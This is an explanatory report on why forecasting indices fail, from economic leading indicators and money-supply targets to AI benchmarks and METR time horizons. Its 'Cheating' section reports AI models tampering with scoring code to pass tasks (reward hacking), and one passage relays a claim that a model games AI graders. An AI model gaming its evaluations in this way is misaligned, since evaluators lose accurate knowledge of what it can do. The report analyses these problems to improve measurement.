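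This optimism came partly from the chart. Interest rates had fallen quickly after the crash, and the service took this as evidence that business was sound. The service also relied on judgements about things the chart's curves could not have shown. Shortly before the crash, it had reassured readers that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would ease credit if a recession threatened to become serious.

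Harvard made the service formally independent in 1928 and confirmed this publicly in 1931 after alumni complained. The forecasting business ended soon afterwards. Government statistics took over much of its role, and researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, developed new leading indicators in the 1930s.

### Was the Depression predictable?

W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor who worked on the forecasts, later recalled that in the summer of 1929 the service's statistical assistant had noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum said he left the warning out of the published report because he saw nothing in current business conditions to justify it and feared that a gloomy forecast could itself do damage.

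Fair and colleagues tested whether the data support this story and whether anyone could have used the data to predict the Depression. They fitted equations to data up to June 1929 and forecast the next two years. They had modern statistical methods and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, neither of which was available to the original forecasters. They also tested the price indices that Fisher used. His forecasts were even more optimistic than Harvard's.

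| Data in the equations | Change in industrial production, June 1929 to June 1931 |
|---|---|
| Past industrial production only | −5% |
| Harvard's curves, with the six-to-twelve-month lag | −2% |
| Harvard's curves, without that lag | −15% |
| Fisher's commodity and share prices | +22% |
| Actual change | −30% |

The forecast of a 15% fall gives Crum's story some support. But it came from a dip in curve A between March and June that does not appear in other share indices of the time, so the dip may have been an error in the curve. When Fair and colleagues added data up to September, the same equations instead forecast an 18% rise in production over the next two years, but production fell by 37%.

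They conclude that the Harvard and Yale forecasting services were systematically too optimistic, but that nothing in the data available to them showed this optimism was unwarranted. In the data from the 1920s, production tended to stay lower after a bad shock, but it did not usually keep falling. A modern statistician would have interpreted the figures much as the two services did, expecting the economy to grow from its new, lower level.

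This result helps to separate a faulty index from an event that the data could not predict. An index was at fault if a better one, using only data available at the time, would have given a clear warning. If every reasonable attempt also misses the event, a better index would not have helped. The Harvard chart did have a fault, because the lag that Persons had found in pre-war data did not hold in 1929. But removing the lag produced a warning in July and a forecast of strong growth in October, so the corrected chart would still have been of little use.

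Economists in 1929 might have been able to predict the Depression by measuring something else, since Fair and colleagues used only simple equations and a handful of monthly series. But forecasters often miss downturns. In *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, Zarnowitz examined ten forecasts for years in which American output fell (1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974). Eight of them predicted continued growth.

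### Stock and Watson's index and the 1990 recession

The American economists James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing a much more sophisticated index in May 1989. Their 1993 paper, *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, explains how it worked and why it soon failed.

They started with four monthly series: industrial production, personal income excluding government benefits, business sales and hours worked. They assumed that these move together because of a single hidden variable, *c*, the overall state of the economy. In simplified form:

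growth in series i = aᵢ + bᵢ × (growth in c) + eᵢ

Here aᵢ is the series' usual growth, bᵢ is how strongly it responds to the economy, and eᵢ is the part of its movement unrelated to the other series.

To forecast *c*, they added seven leading indicators, which they selected from a list of 55 using data from 1959 to 1988. These were housing permits, unfilled orders for durable goods, the dollar's exchange rate, the number of people working part-time because business was slack, and three measures of interest rates.

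Their model then simulated thousands of possible futures. A future counted as a recession if growth in *c* stayed below a threshold for six months in a row, or for seven months out of nine. An equivalent rule defined expansions. The probability of a recession six months ahead was the share of recessions among the futures that fitted either pattern.

The index performed well on the data that Stock and Watson had used to build it. In the 32 months when it put the probability of a recession at 75% or higher, the economy was in recession six months later 25 times. In the 251 months when it put the probability below 25%, this happened only 4 times.

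It was also accurate on new data at first. It forecast the slowdown of spring 1989, and until April 1990 its errors in forecasting growth were about half as large as they had been on the old data. Then the economy peaked in July 1990. With that month's data, the index put the probability of a recession six months later at 3%. In August, it forecast that economic activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months. Activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%. (Stock and Watson's measure swings more than national output does, so the error was equivalent to just over six percentage points of output growth.)

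They checked several possible explanations:

- **The definition of a recession.** Changing the thresholds, or allowing recessions as short as four months, hardly affected the probabilities.
- **Revised data.** Estimates of October's fall in industrial production ranged from almost 11% to 7.6%, at an annual rate. But using revised figures typically changed the index's six-month forecast by less than 0.4 percentage points.
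- **Too complicated a model.** A much simpler model using the same seven indicators did about as badly.
- **The choice of indicators.** This was the main problem.

The interest rate measures were especially misleading. Before earlier recessions, short-term government interest rates had risen above long-term ones, and companies had paid unusually high rates compared with the government. Neither happened in 1990:

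| Economic peak | Ten-year minus one-year government yield | Commercial paper rate minus Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | −0.61 | 1.60 |
| January 1980 | −1.59 | 0.96 |
| July 1981 | −1.39 | 1.13 |
| July 1990 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The figures are in percentage points and are for the month before each peak, except that the 0.38 is for July 1990 itself.

In Stock and Watson's interpretation, recessions since 1969 had followed tight monetary policy, which shows up in interest rates. Policy was much less tight in 1990, when consumers and businesses suddenly became pessimistic and it was uncertain whether there would be a war in the Persian Gulf. An index designed around recessions that followed tight policy was therefore poorly suited to the 1990 recession.

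They also looked for indicators that would have done better, but almost all of the 45 they examined performed badly. They built an index from a different set of seven indicators that would have given recession probabilities of 84% to 92% between July and October 1990. It kept only housing permits from the original index, and its new indicators included job advertisements, share prices and consumer sentiment. But they had put some of these among the candidates because those indicators did well in 1990. The same index would have given little advance warning of the recessions that began in 1969 and 1973, and only ambiguous signals before the next two. Averaging the forecasts from 41 indicators was hardly better than always predicting the same growth rate.

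The next recession, in 2001, shows how hard it would have been to repair the index. Stock and Watson (2003) found in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?* that share prices, unemployment claims and the gap between long and short interest rates pointed to slower growth, although none predicted how sharp the slowdown would be. Housing starts and consumer sentiment gave little warning. Someone who had replaced the interest rate measures with housing and sentiment after 1990 would have been worse prepared for 2001.

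The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago later used another of Stock and Watson's methods to combine 85 monthly series into a National Activity Index. The index mainly measures how the economy is doing now, which is easier than predicting whether a recession will start in six months.

### Money supply in Britain and the United States

Inflation-adjusted M2, a broad measure of the money supply, was one of the few indicators that did relatively well in 1990. Forecasts that used it in mid-1990 were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 for Stock and Watson's index. Stock and Watson still left it out of their alternative indices because other economists had shown that its relation to output was unstable, particularly during the 1980s. Britain and the United States had by then learned this through their own economic policies.

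The reason for watching the money supply is an identity:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average pound or dollar pays for something the economy produces. For small changes, money growth plus velocity growth equals inflation plus output growth. If velocity rises by 3% a year, 5% growth in money means about 8% growth in total spending. If velocity starts falling by 3% a year, the same growth in money means only about 2% growth in spending. The identity is always true, but it is useful for forecasting only if velocity is predictable.

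In 1980, the British government made the growth of sterling M3 the centre of its plan to reduce inflation. Sterling M3 consisted of cash and sterling bank deposits, and the target for its growth in the first year was 7% to 11%. Sterling M3 grew much faster than that, which should have meant that inflation would stay high, but inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to less than 5% in 1983.

Earlier controls on bank deposits are part of the explanation. For much of the 1970s, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks and their customers responded by moving business into forms that the money figures did not include. When the Bank ended the penalties in June 1980, much of this business moved back, and sterling M3 jumped even though people had not decided to spend more. The government abandoned its sterling M3 target in the mid-1980s, then tried to stabilise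 the exchange rate, and in 1992 adopted a target for inflation itself.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had described the general problem in 1975. Goodhart's law states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

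Goodhart's version is about a relation between two things. Sterling M3 could remain an accurate count of cash and deposits while losing its connection with inflation. His version also describes a tendency, so it doesn't imply that every target becomes useless.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique. An economic model describes how people behave, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. His argument can be put like this:

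yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is chance, λ is the rule the government follows, and θ is the set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. Because θ depends on λ, a new policy rule changes the parameters, so a model fitted under the old rule can wrongly predict the new policy's effects.

For example, suppose that every past tax cut was permanent and that households spent most of the extra money. A model based on this history would overestimate how much a temporary tax cut would increase spending, because households that expect taxes to rise again will save more of the money.

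The Lucas critique is about predicting the effects of a change in policy. If the policy rule stays the same, the parameters may too, and the model may still forecast well. Goodhart's law covers a narrower case, someone trying to use a particular statistical relation for control. The Lucas critique can apply even if nobody is targeting the index.

In October 1979, the US Federal Reserve began to concentrate on controlling the money supply. The velocity of M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking accounts, had risen by about 3% a year for decades, but in the early 1980s it began to fall. From 1981, banks throughout the country could pay interest on checking accounts, which gave people a reason to keep savings in accounts that counted as M1. In 1986, M1 grew by more than 15%, but inflation averaged only about 4% over the next two years.

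The Federal Reserve stopped setting a target for M1 in 1987 and gave M2 less weight from 1993, steering the economy with short-term interest rates instead. Zarnowitz concludes that models based on the money supply did not forecast dependably, even though the policy had brought inflation down. The American models probably failed more because of changes in banking than because of Goodhart's law, since M1 had come to include people's savings as well as money they planned to spend.

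### The recession that didn't come

The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, publishes an index of ten leading indicators, which it took over from the US Department of Commerce in 1995. Six of them are building permits, share prices, unemployment claims, credit conditions, consumer expectations and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The other four are working hours in manufacturing and three measures of manufacturers' new orders.

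People have often treated three monthly falls in a row as a recession warning. Stock and Watson found some evidence that this rule contained information about the more distant future that their own index missed.

The Conference Board's index started to fall in early 2022. By September, after six monthly falls, the organisation was warning of a recession, and that autumn it expected one to begin around the end of the year. The economy kept growing, so the Conference Board repeatedly postponed the expected start during 2023. In February 2024, it announced that the index no longer signalled a recession, although the index had just fallen again and was more than 10% below its peak. US output grew by 2.5% to 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

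One likely reason for the false alarm is that manufacturing provides four of the index's ten indicators but only about a tenth of American output. People bought unusually large quantities of goods during the pandemic and later shifted their spending back towards services. Orders for goods could therefore weaken while the rest of the economy continued to grow.

Another likely reason is that conditions were unusual. Many households still had savings from the pandemic, which helped them keep spending as interest rates rose. Short-term interest rates climbed above long-term ones, as they had before the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, but this time no recession followed. The same indicator had also failed in 1990, when it missed a recession that did happen.

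We can't tell from one false alarm how much each explanation contributed, or whether the index will work next time. The Conference Board still publishes the index, and nothing has replaced it.

### Five ways for an index to fail

These cases suggest five causes of failure, which can occur together:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural change | The economy changes in a way that breaks the old relation | Interest-bearing checking accounts changed what M1 measured | See whether the relation still holds in recent data alone |
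| Use as a target | People change their behaviour in response to attempts to control the measure | British banks moved business out of the official money figures, then back again | Compare it with related measures that nobody is trying to control |
| Outdated composition | The components no longer represent the economy well | Manufacturing has a large role in the Conference Board's index | Compare it with a broader measure |
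| Fitting to past data | The designers choose components or rules that suit the past too closely | Persons found Harvard's lag in the same data that the service advertised as a test | Test it on data from after its design was fixed |
| Revision of the data | The figures available at the time differ from the final ones | The Commerce Department's leading index forecast output less well on the original figures | Repeat old forecasts using the figures as first published |

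In 1991, the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the Commerce Department's index. It had seemed useful for forecasting output when researchers used the latest version of its history, but much of that advantage disappeared when Diebold and Rudebusch used only the figures available to forecasters at the time. Over the years, the department had corrected the underlying data and, after seeing how earlier versions of the index performed, changed its components and weights.

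## When does an AI benchmark or index stop measuring capability?

An AI benchmark can go from very hard to useless for comparing the best models in little more than a year, whereas economists relied on the velocity of money for decades before it became unpredictable.

A benchmark has stopped measuring capability when its scores rise without models becoming more capable, or when models improve but their scores barely change. Outsiders can often spot either problem from published figures.

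### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best models now score too near the top for the test to separate them.

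The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%, so even a perfect model could have scored only about 60%, and a score of 5% corresponds to about 8% on a version without errors. Astra's score is from a corrected version from June 2026, which has 43 problems instead of 50. The correction makes little difference to a rise this large, but it would have mattered a lot for a mid-range score, since 30% on the original corresponds to 50% without errors.

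The ECI's formula gives a rough idea of how long a benchmark should last. Going from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 4.39/a points of capability, where a is the benchmark's slope. If the best models gain about 15 points a year:

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (15a)

This comes to 3.7 years for WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 1.4 years for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A steep benchmark separates similar models well but saturates sooner. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 8% to nearly 98% in 1.2 years. Either its problems are unusually similar in difficulty, or models improved faster at mathematics than they did overall.

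Near the top of a benchmark, the loss of precision can amount to many months of progress. With n problems and a score of p, the standard error of the estimated capability is roughly

standard error = 1 / (a√(np(1 − p)))

With 43 problems and an assumed slope of 0.2, the standard error of a model's estimated capability is 1.5 points at a score of 50% and 5 points at 97.6%. At the higher score, a 95% interval would cover about 16 months of progress.

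Outsiders can watch for saturation by comparing the best score with the highest achievable score. But the highest achievable score depends on how many problems are faulty, which may take years to discover.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

The bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a model solves one if its fix passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. A test might, for example, require a function name that the bug description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

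About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so a model far better at programming than the record-holder might have scored only about three points higher.

Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. Near the top of the benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. The models Epoch had tested together solved 87% of the problems, so some must have passed faulty tests, either from memory or because their fix happened to match the original.

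Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified hinted at a fault before the audit. During 2025, the record score rose by nine points, compared with 47 on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld. Some slowing is normal at high scores, but even on the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the gain was only about a quarter as large as on the other two. That doesn't prove a fault, since the three benchmarks may have different slopes, but it was a good reason to look for one. Checking for remembered answers requires a different comparison, between a model's scores on old problems and its scores on similar problems written after its training ended.

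Even a few faulty tasks can prevent forecasters from measuring very high reliability. If 2% of tasks are impossible, a perfect model succeeds only 98% of the time, so forecasters can't measure the length of tasks it can complete with 99% reliability.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. People can solve all of these environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

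Astra's higher score is closer to what it can do when someone sets it up well, but the lower score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, and the foundation treats that score as the like-for-like figure. It would be a mistake to compare Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from July with Astra's 99.9% and attribute the whole difference to the models.

The gap is large even if we ignore the distortion near 100%. Suppose the higher score had been only 95%, and ARC-AGI-3 has the slope Epoch estimated for ARC-AGI. The difference between the harnesses would then equal about 11 points on the ECI, or nine months of progress.

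An outsider can check a benchmark's ranking by looking for a model tested with two harnesses. If switching harnesses changes its score by more than the gap between rival models, the ranking isn't reliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites research showing that a fixed compute limit can also understate what models can do or change their ranking.

When Epoch has several scores for the same model and benchmark from different settings, it uses the highest. That suits a measure of capability, but it means the index can rise partly because people have found better ways to run a model.

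### Too few long tasks

Time horizons have no maximum, so when a task suite saturates, the estimates become uncertain instead of clustering near 100% as scores do. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, the data provide only a weak upper bound on its time horizon.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, two months earlier, was already very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which METR's chart showed along with the point estimate. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

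In January 2026, METR (2026) tried to address saturation in its task suite by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the larger suite nearly saturated. Longer tasks are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can set aside that much time.

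The time people take to complete the existing tasks is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

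The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks in the same proportion moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if, for example, METR had given the hardest tasks to its best programmers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

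### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a task without doing it, perhaps by tampering with the code that scores their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least about 24 times the lowest, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

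A difference this large can come from just a few tasks. On METR's typical curve, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours should pass about 43% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours should pass about 92%. If there are five such tasks, the first model would pass about two and the second four or five. METR's fit uses all the tasks, so the real calculation is more complicated, but the long tasks strongly influence the result.

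It isn't obvious which figure a forecaster should use, because a pass obtained by cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. The model may never have tried. The lowest figure is probably the best choice as a rough lower bound, as long as METR scored earlier models' cheating in the same way.

METR published all three figures, so the problem was easy to see. When an evaluator publishes only one, readers have reason to ask whether anyone read the records of the successful attempts, and how many they rejected. Some tasks are also easier to cheat on than others. When METR revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

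### Optimising for the test

Developers can raise a score before testing begins by choosing or training a model to suit the test. For example, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second-place rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version that earned this rank was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

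*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best result inflates a score even without any special training. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

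A high score from a version that nobody can buy or download is a warning sign that a benchmark may have stopped measuring capability. User disappointment is a weaker sign. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high scores. He argues that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and users may dislike a model for reasons unrelated to its capability.

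Developers could optimise for time horizons too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic fighting to outdo each other's scores. This competition gives both companies a reason to optimise for the kind of task METR uses, but it doesn't show that they have.

### Why a composite index lasts longer

A composite index such as the ECI is less vulnerable to these failures. Scores on a saturated benchmark give little information about the best models' capability, so newer benchmarks have more influence on the estimates. Because the index combines 59 benchmarks, a fault in one also has less effect. Epoch adjusts scores for known error rates, and it uses only the newer result when a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath.

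But averaging is only good at removing errors that are independent of one another. If the errors on n benchmarks each have a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the average error = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 59 independent benchmarks, this is 0.13σ. If the correlation is 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, it rises to 0.56σ, and the 59 benchmarks provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding thousands more benchmarks with the same correlation would barely reduce the 0.56σ.

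AI benchmarks share a bias towards tidy tasks with checkable answers. Developers can easily train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a harsher version of this criticism. He points out that METR's tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR had already listed these differences itself, and it also says that AI agents do worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That seems too strong, since time horizons at least show which models are better at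 a useful kind of work. But he is right that a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean a model can do two days of someone's job.

More realistic tasks don't entirely solve the problem. OpenAI built GDPval, one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, from real tasks in many occupations with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained small. The article's author also gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. For one of them, an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments that he would rather have started again. Three tasks and one judge aren't much evidence, but they illustrate what an average of benchmark scores can miss.

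Revising an index can also change the progress it measures, and revisions are unavoidable because tasks that are no longer useful need to be replaced. METR's January revision lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, depending on the GPT-4 version, although none of the models had changed.

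### An audit of the public evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, so his preprint audits the data instead. He collected records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (meaning anyone can download them). He logged 144 events, including releases, test results and benchmark corrections, with the source of each. He then checked whether the records could be joined into the kind of trend that forecasters use, and found three bottlenecks.

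To forecast capability from training compute, a researcher needs data on both for the same models. Costa found training compute estimates for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. None of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon, and none of the closed systems released in 2026 had a training compute estimate. These gaps result from what companies disclose and which models METR tests, so they are not random.

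**Weak links between versions of a test.** Seven systems had horizons on both METR's old suite and its new one. Costa compared them on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same amount, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Costa's estimate was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones could mistake this for faster progress. (The new suite may still be the more accurate of the two.)

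He also compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope was 0.976 on a logistic scale but 1.312 in ordinary percentages, so the new test appeared to stretch the differences between models only when he used percentages. With so few models, both comparisons could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take between 23 and 31 models tested on both benchmarks.

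The audit depends heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of its 71 measurements, or 73%. Costa squares each source's share and adds the results, which gives 0.542. The inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration. If METR's tasks or methods have a consistent fault, most of the measurements have it too.

The last result overstates the concentration. Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons, which made those horizons more likely to appear in his count. Also, 52 is exactly twice 26, the number of systems with both a 50% and an 80% horizon. Both of a system's horizons come from the same curve, so counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Still, nobody else has produced a comparable series to check METR's against.

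Costa proposes, among other remedies, testing the same group of open-weight models on every new version of a benchmark. Developers can't withdraw or quietly change a model that researchers have already downloaded, so it can serve as a fixed reference for comparing versions.

### METR's newer tasks

METR addressed some of these problems in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

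Results for tasks with checkable answers continued the earlier trend. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A composite of tidy benchmarks would hide this kind of difference. But two tasks can't show how wide the gap is in general, and staff opinions about usefulness are harder for outsiders to check than an automatic score. These results also don't yet show how fast models are improving at judgement, which a forecaster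 would need to know.

The new suite helps with the shortage of long tasks by adding ones that Newsroom America describes as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. Estimating these times is much cheaper than paying people for weeks of work, but it makes the uncertainty about human times more important.

### What carries over from economics

The Conference Board's index is outdated because it overrepresents manufacturing, and measures of AI capability may similarly overrepresent coding and mathematics. Revisions to AI benchmarks can be more disruptive than revisions to economic statistics, because AI evaluators often replace the tasks themselves, while statisticians usually revise figures about the same economy.

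Goodhart's law also applies to AI benchmarks, perhaps more directly than in economics. British banks distorted the money supply figures as a side effect of avoiding penalties, whereas AI developers want the high score itself because it helps them sell the model.

Structural change is a less exact parallel. New training methods can change how scores relate to usefulness, and reinforcement learning may have done so by favouring tasks with checkable answers. Yet the ECI's trend gave a fairly accurate forecast across the arrival of reasoning models, so even a major change in technology doesn't always break the index's own trend.

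Forecasters using the ECI risk overfitting to past data mainly when they choose which years to extrapolate from, because Epoch didn't select the index's benchmarks for how well they predicted a later outcome, which is how Stock and Watson selected their indicators.

AI benchmarks and indices can fail in several ways that have no real counterpart in economics. Benchmark scores can't rise above 100%, models can memorise the answers, and evaluators have to choose a harness. Economists can also see that an index failed because they eventually learn how much output grew. Nobody ever publishes a final figure for general capability, so AI forecasters have to rely more on warning signs.

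### When to demote an index

The cases above suggest five signs that a forecaster should rely less on an index. The thresholds are rules of thumb, not results from any study.

| Sign | Rule of thumb | What to stop using the index for |
|---|---|---|
| Little room below the ceiling | The best models score above 90% of what is achievable after allowing for faulty tasks | Comparing the best models or forecasting their next gain |
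| A ranking that changes with the harness | Two reasonable harnesses put the leading models in a different order | Comparing models that people tested in different ways |
| Wide intervals | The 95% interval for the best model covers more than a year of progress | Judging whether progress has recently sped up or slowed |
| Disagreement with new, unseen tasks | Models do clearly worse on new tasks than on old ones of similar difficulty | Measuring general capability |
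| Scores that rise while results in use do not | Two successive models bring clear gains in scores and none in measured work | Forecasting usefulness |

The last sign is the hardest to judge, because results in use can keep improving, but more slowly than scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents were becoming more useful, even if the benchmark-based horizons greatly exaggerated how useful they were.

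On these criteria, forecasters should no longer use METR's January suite to judge whether progress is speeding up, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers 15 months. The ECI does better because it still has unsaturated benchmarks and its 90% range for the next record-setting model covers seven to eight months. It remains a reasonable basis for forecasting the general capability of released models on checkable tasks, but a poor one for forecasting how much work they'll do.

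A benchmark that no longer separates the best systems can still be useful for testing weaker models. FrontierMath Tier 4 has reached that point, but it could show how far behind a smaller or cheaper model is.

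## Have insiders forecast better than outsiders in economics and finance?

When a public index becomes unreliable, forecasters can instead ask people with private information. Economists can measure how much this helps because the US Federal Reserve eventually publishes its internal forecasts and American company insiders must report their share trades.

An insider's advantage can come from three sources. Insiders may have data earlier, as a shopkeeper knows this week's sales before any statistician does. They may interpret data that everyone has better than outsiders do, usually because their organisation pays more people to study it. They may also control the outcome, as a manager does when she forecasts that a factory will close and then closes it.

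Each of the insiders' advantages can disappear. Early access to data stops helping once the data are published, skilled interpretation helps little when outcomes are unpredictable, and control doesn't protect insiders from shocks that start elsewhere. Outsiders who rely on insiders' statements also have to consider whether the insiders have a reason to mislead.

### The Federal Reserve's staff

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation and output in a document long known as the Greenbook. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for about five years. In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer (2000) tested whether private forecasters would have gained from seeing them. The figures below come from the study's 1996 version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior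 of Interest Rates*.

The staff forecasts ran from November 1965 to December 1991. Romer and Romer compared them with two surveys of forecasters, Blue Chip Economic Indicators and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and with the forecasts of a company called Data Resources. For each, they estimated:

actual inflation − private forecast = α + β × (Fed forecast − private forecast)

Suppose the private forecast is 4% and the Fed's is 3%. Ignoring α, which was usually close to zero, a β of 0 means the best guess is still 4%, so the Fed's forecast adds nothing. A β of 0.5 means the best guess is 3.5%, and a β of 1 means that the private forecaster should just copy the Fed. These were the estimates of β for inflation:

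| Quarters ahead | Blue Chip | Data Resources | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

Only the first Blue Chip figure could easily be zero. For forecasts two or more quarters ahead, a private forecaster with access to the Greenbook should have disregarded his own inflation forecast.

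Some of the strongest evidence came from the early 1980s, when the Fed's staff correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation and private forecasters did not. But the estimates stayed around 1 when Romer and Romer left out October 1979 to December 1984. The results also held when they used the Fed's forecast from the month before the private one. Someone who had all three private forecasts would still have gained from seeing the Fed's, except when forecasting the current quarter.

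Romer and Romer doubted that earlier access to data could explain the Fed's advantage. The Fed receives most statistics only a few days before the public, which shouldn't help much in forecasting inflation a year ahead. Its large advantage in forecasting current-quarter output may be an exception, because the Fed itself compiles the index of industrial production.

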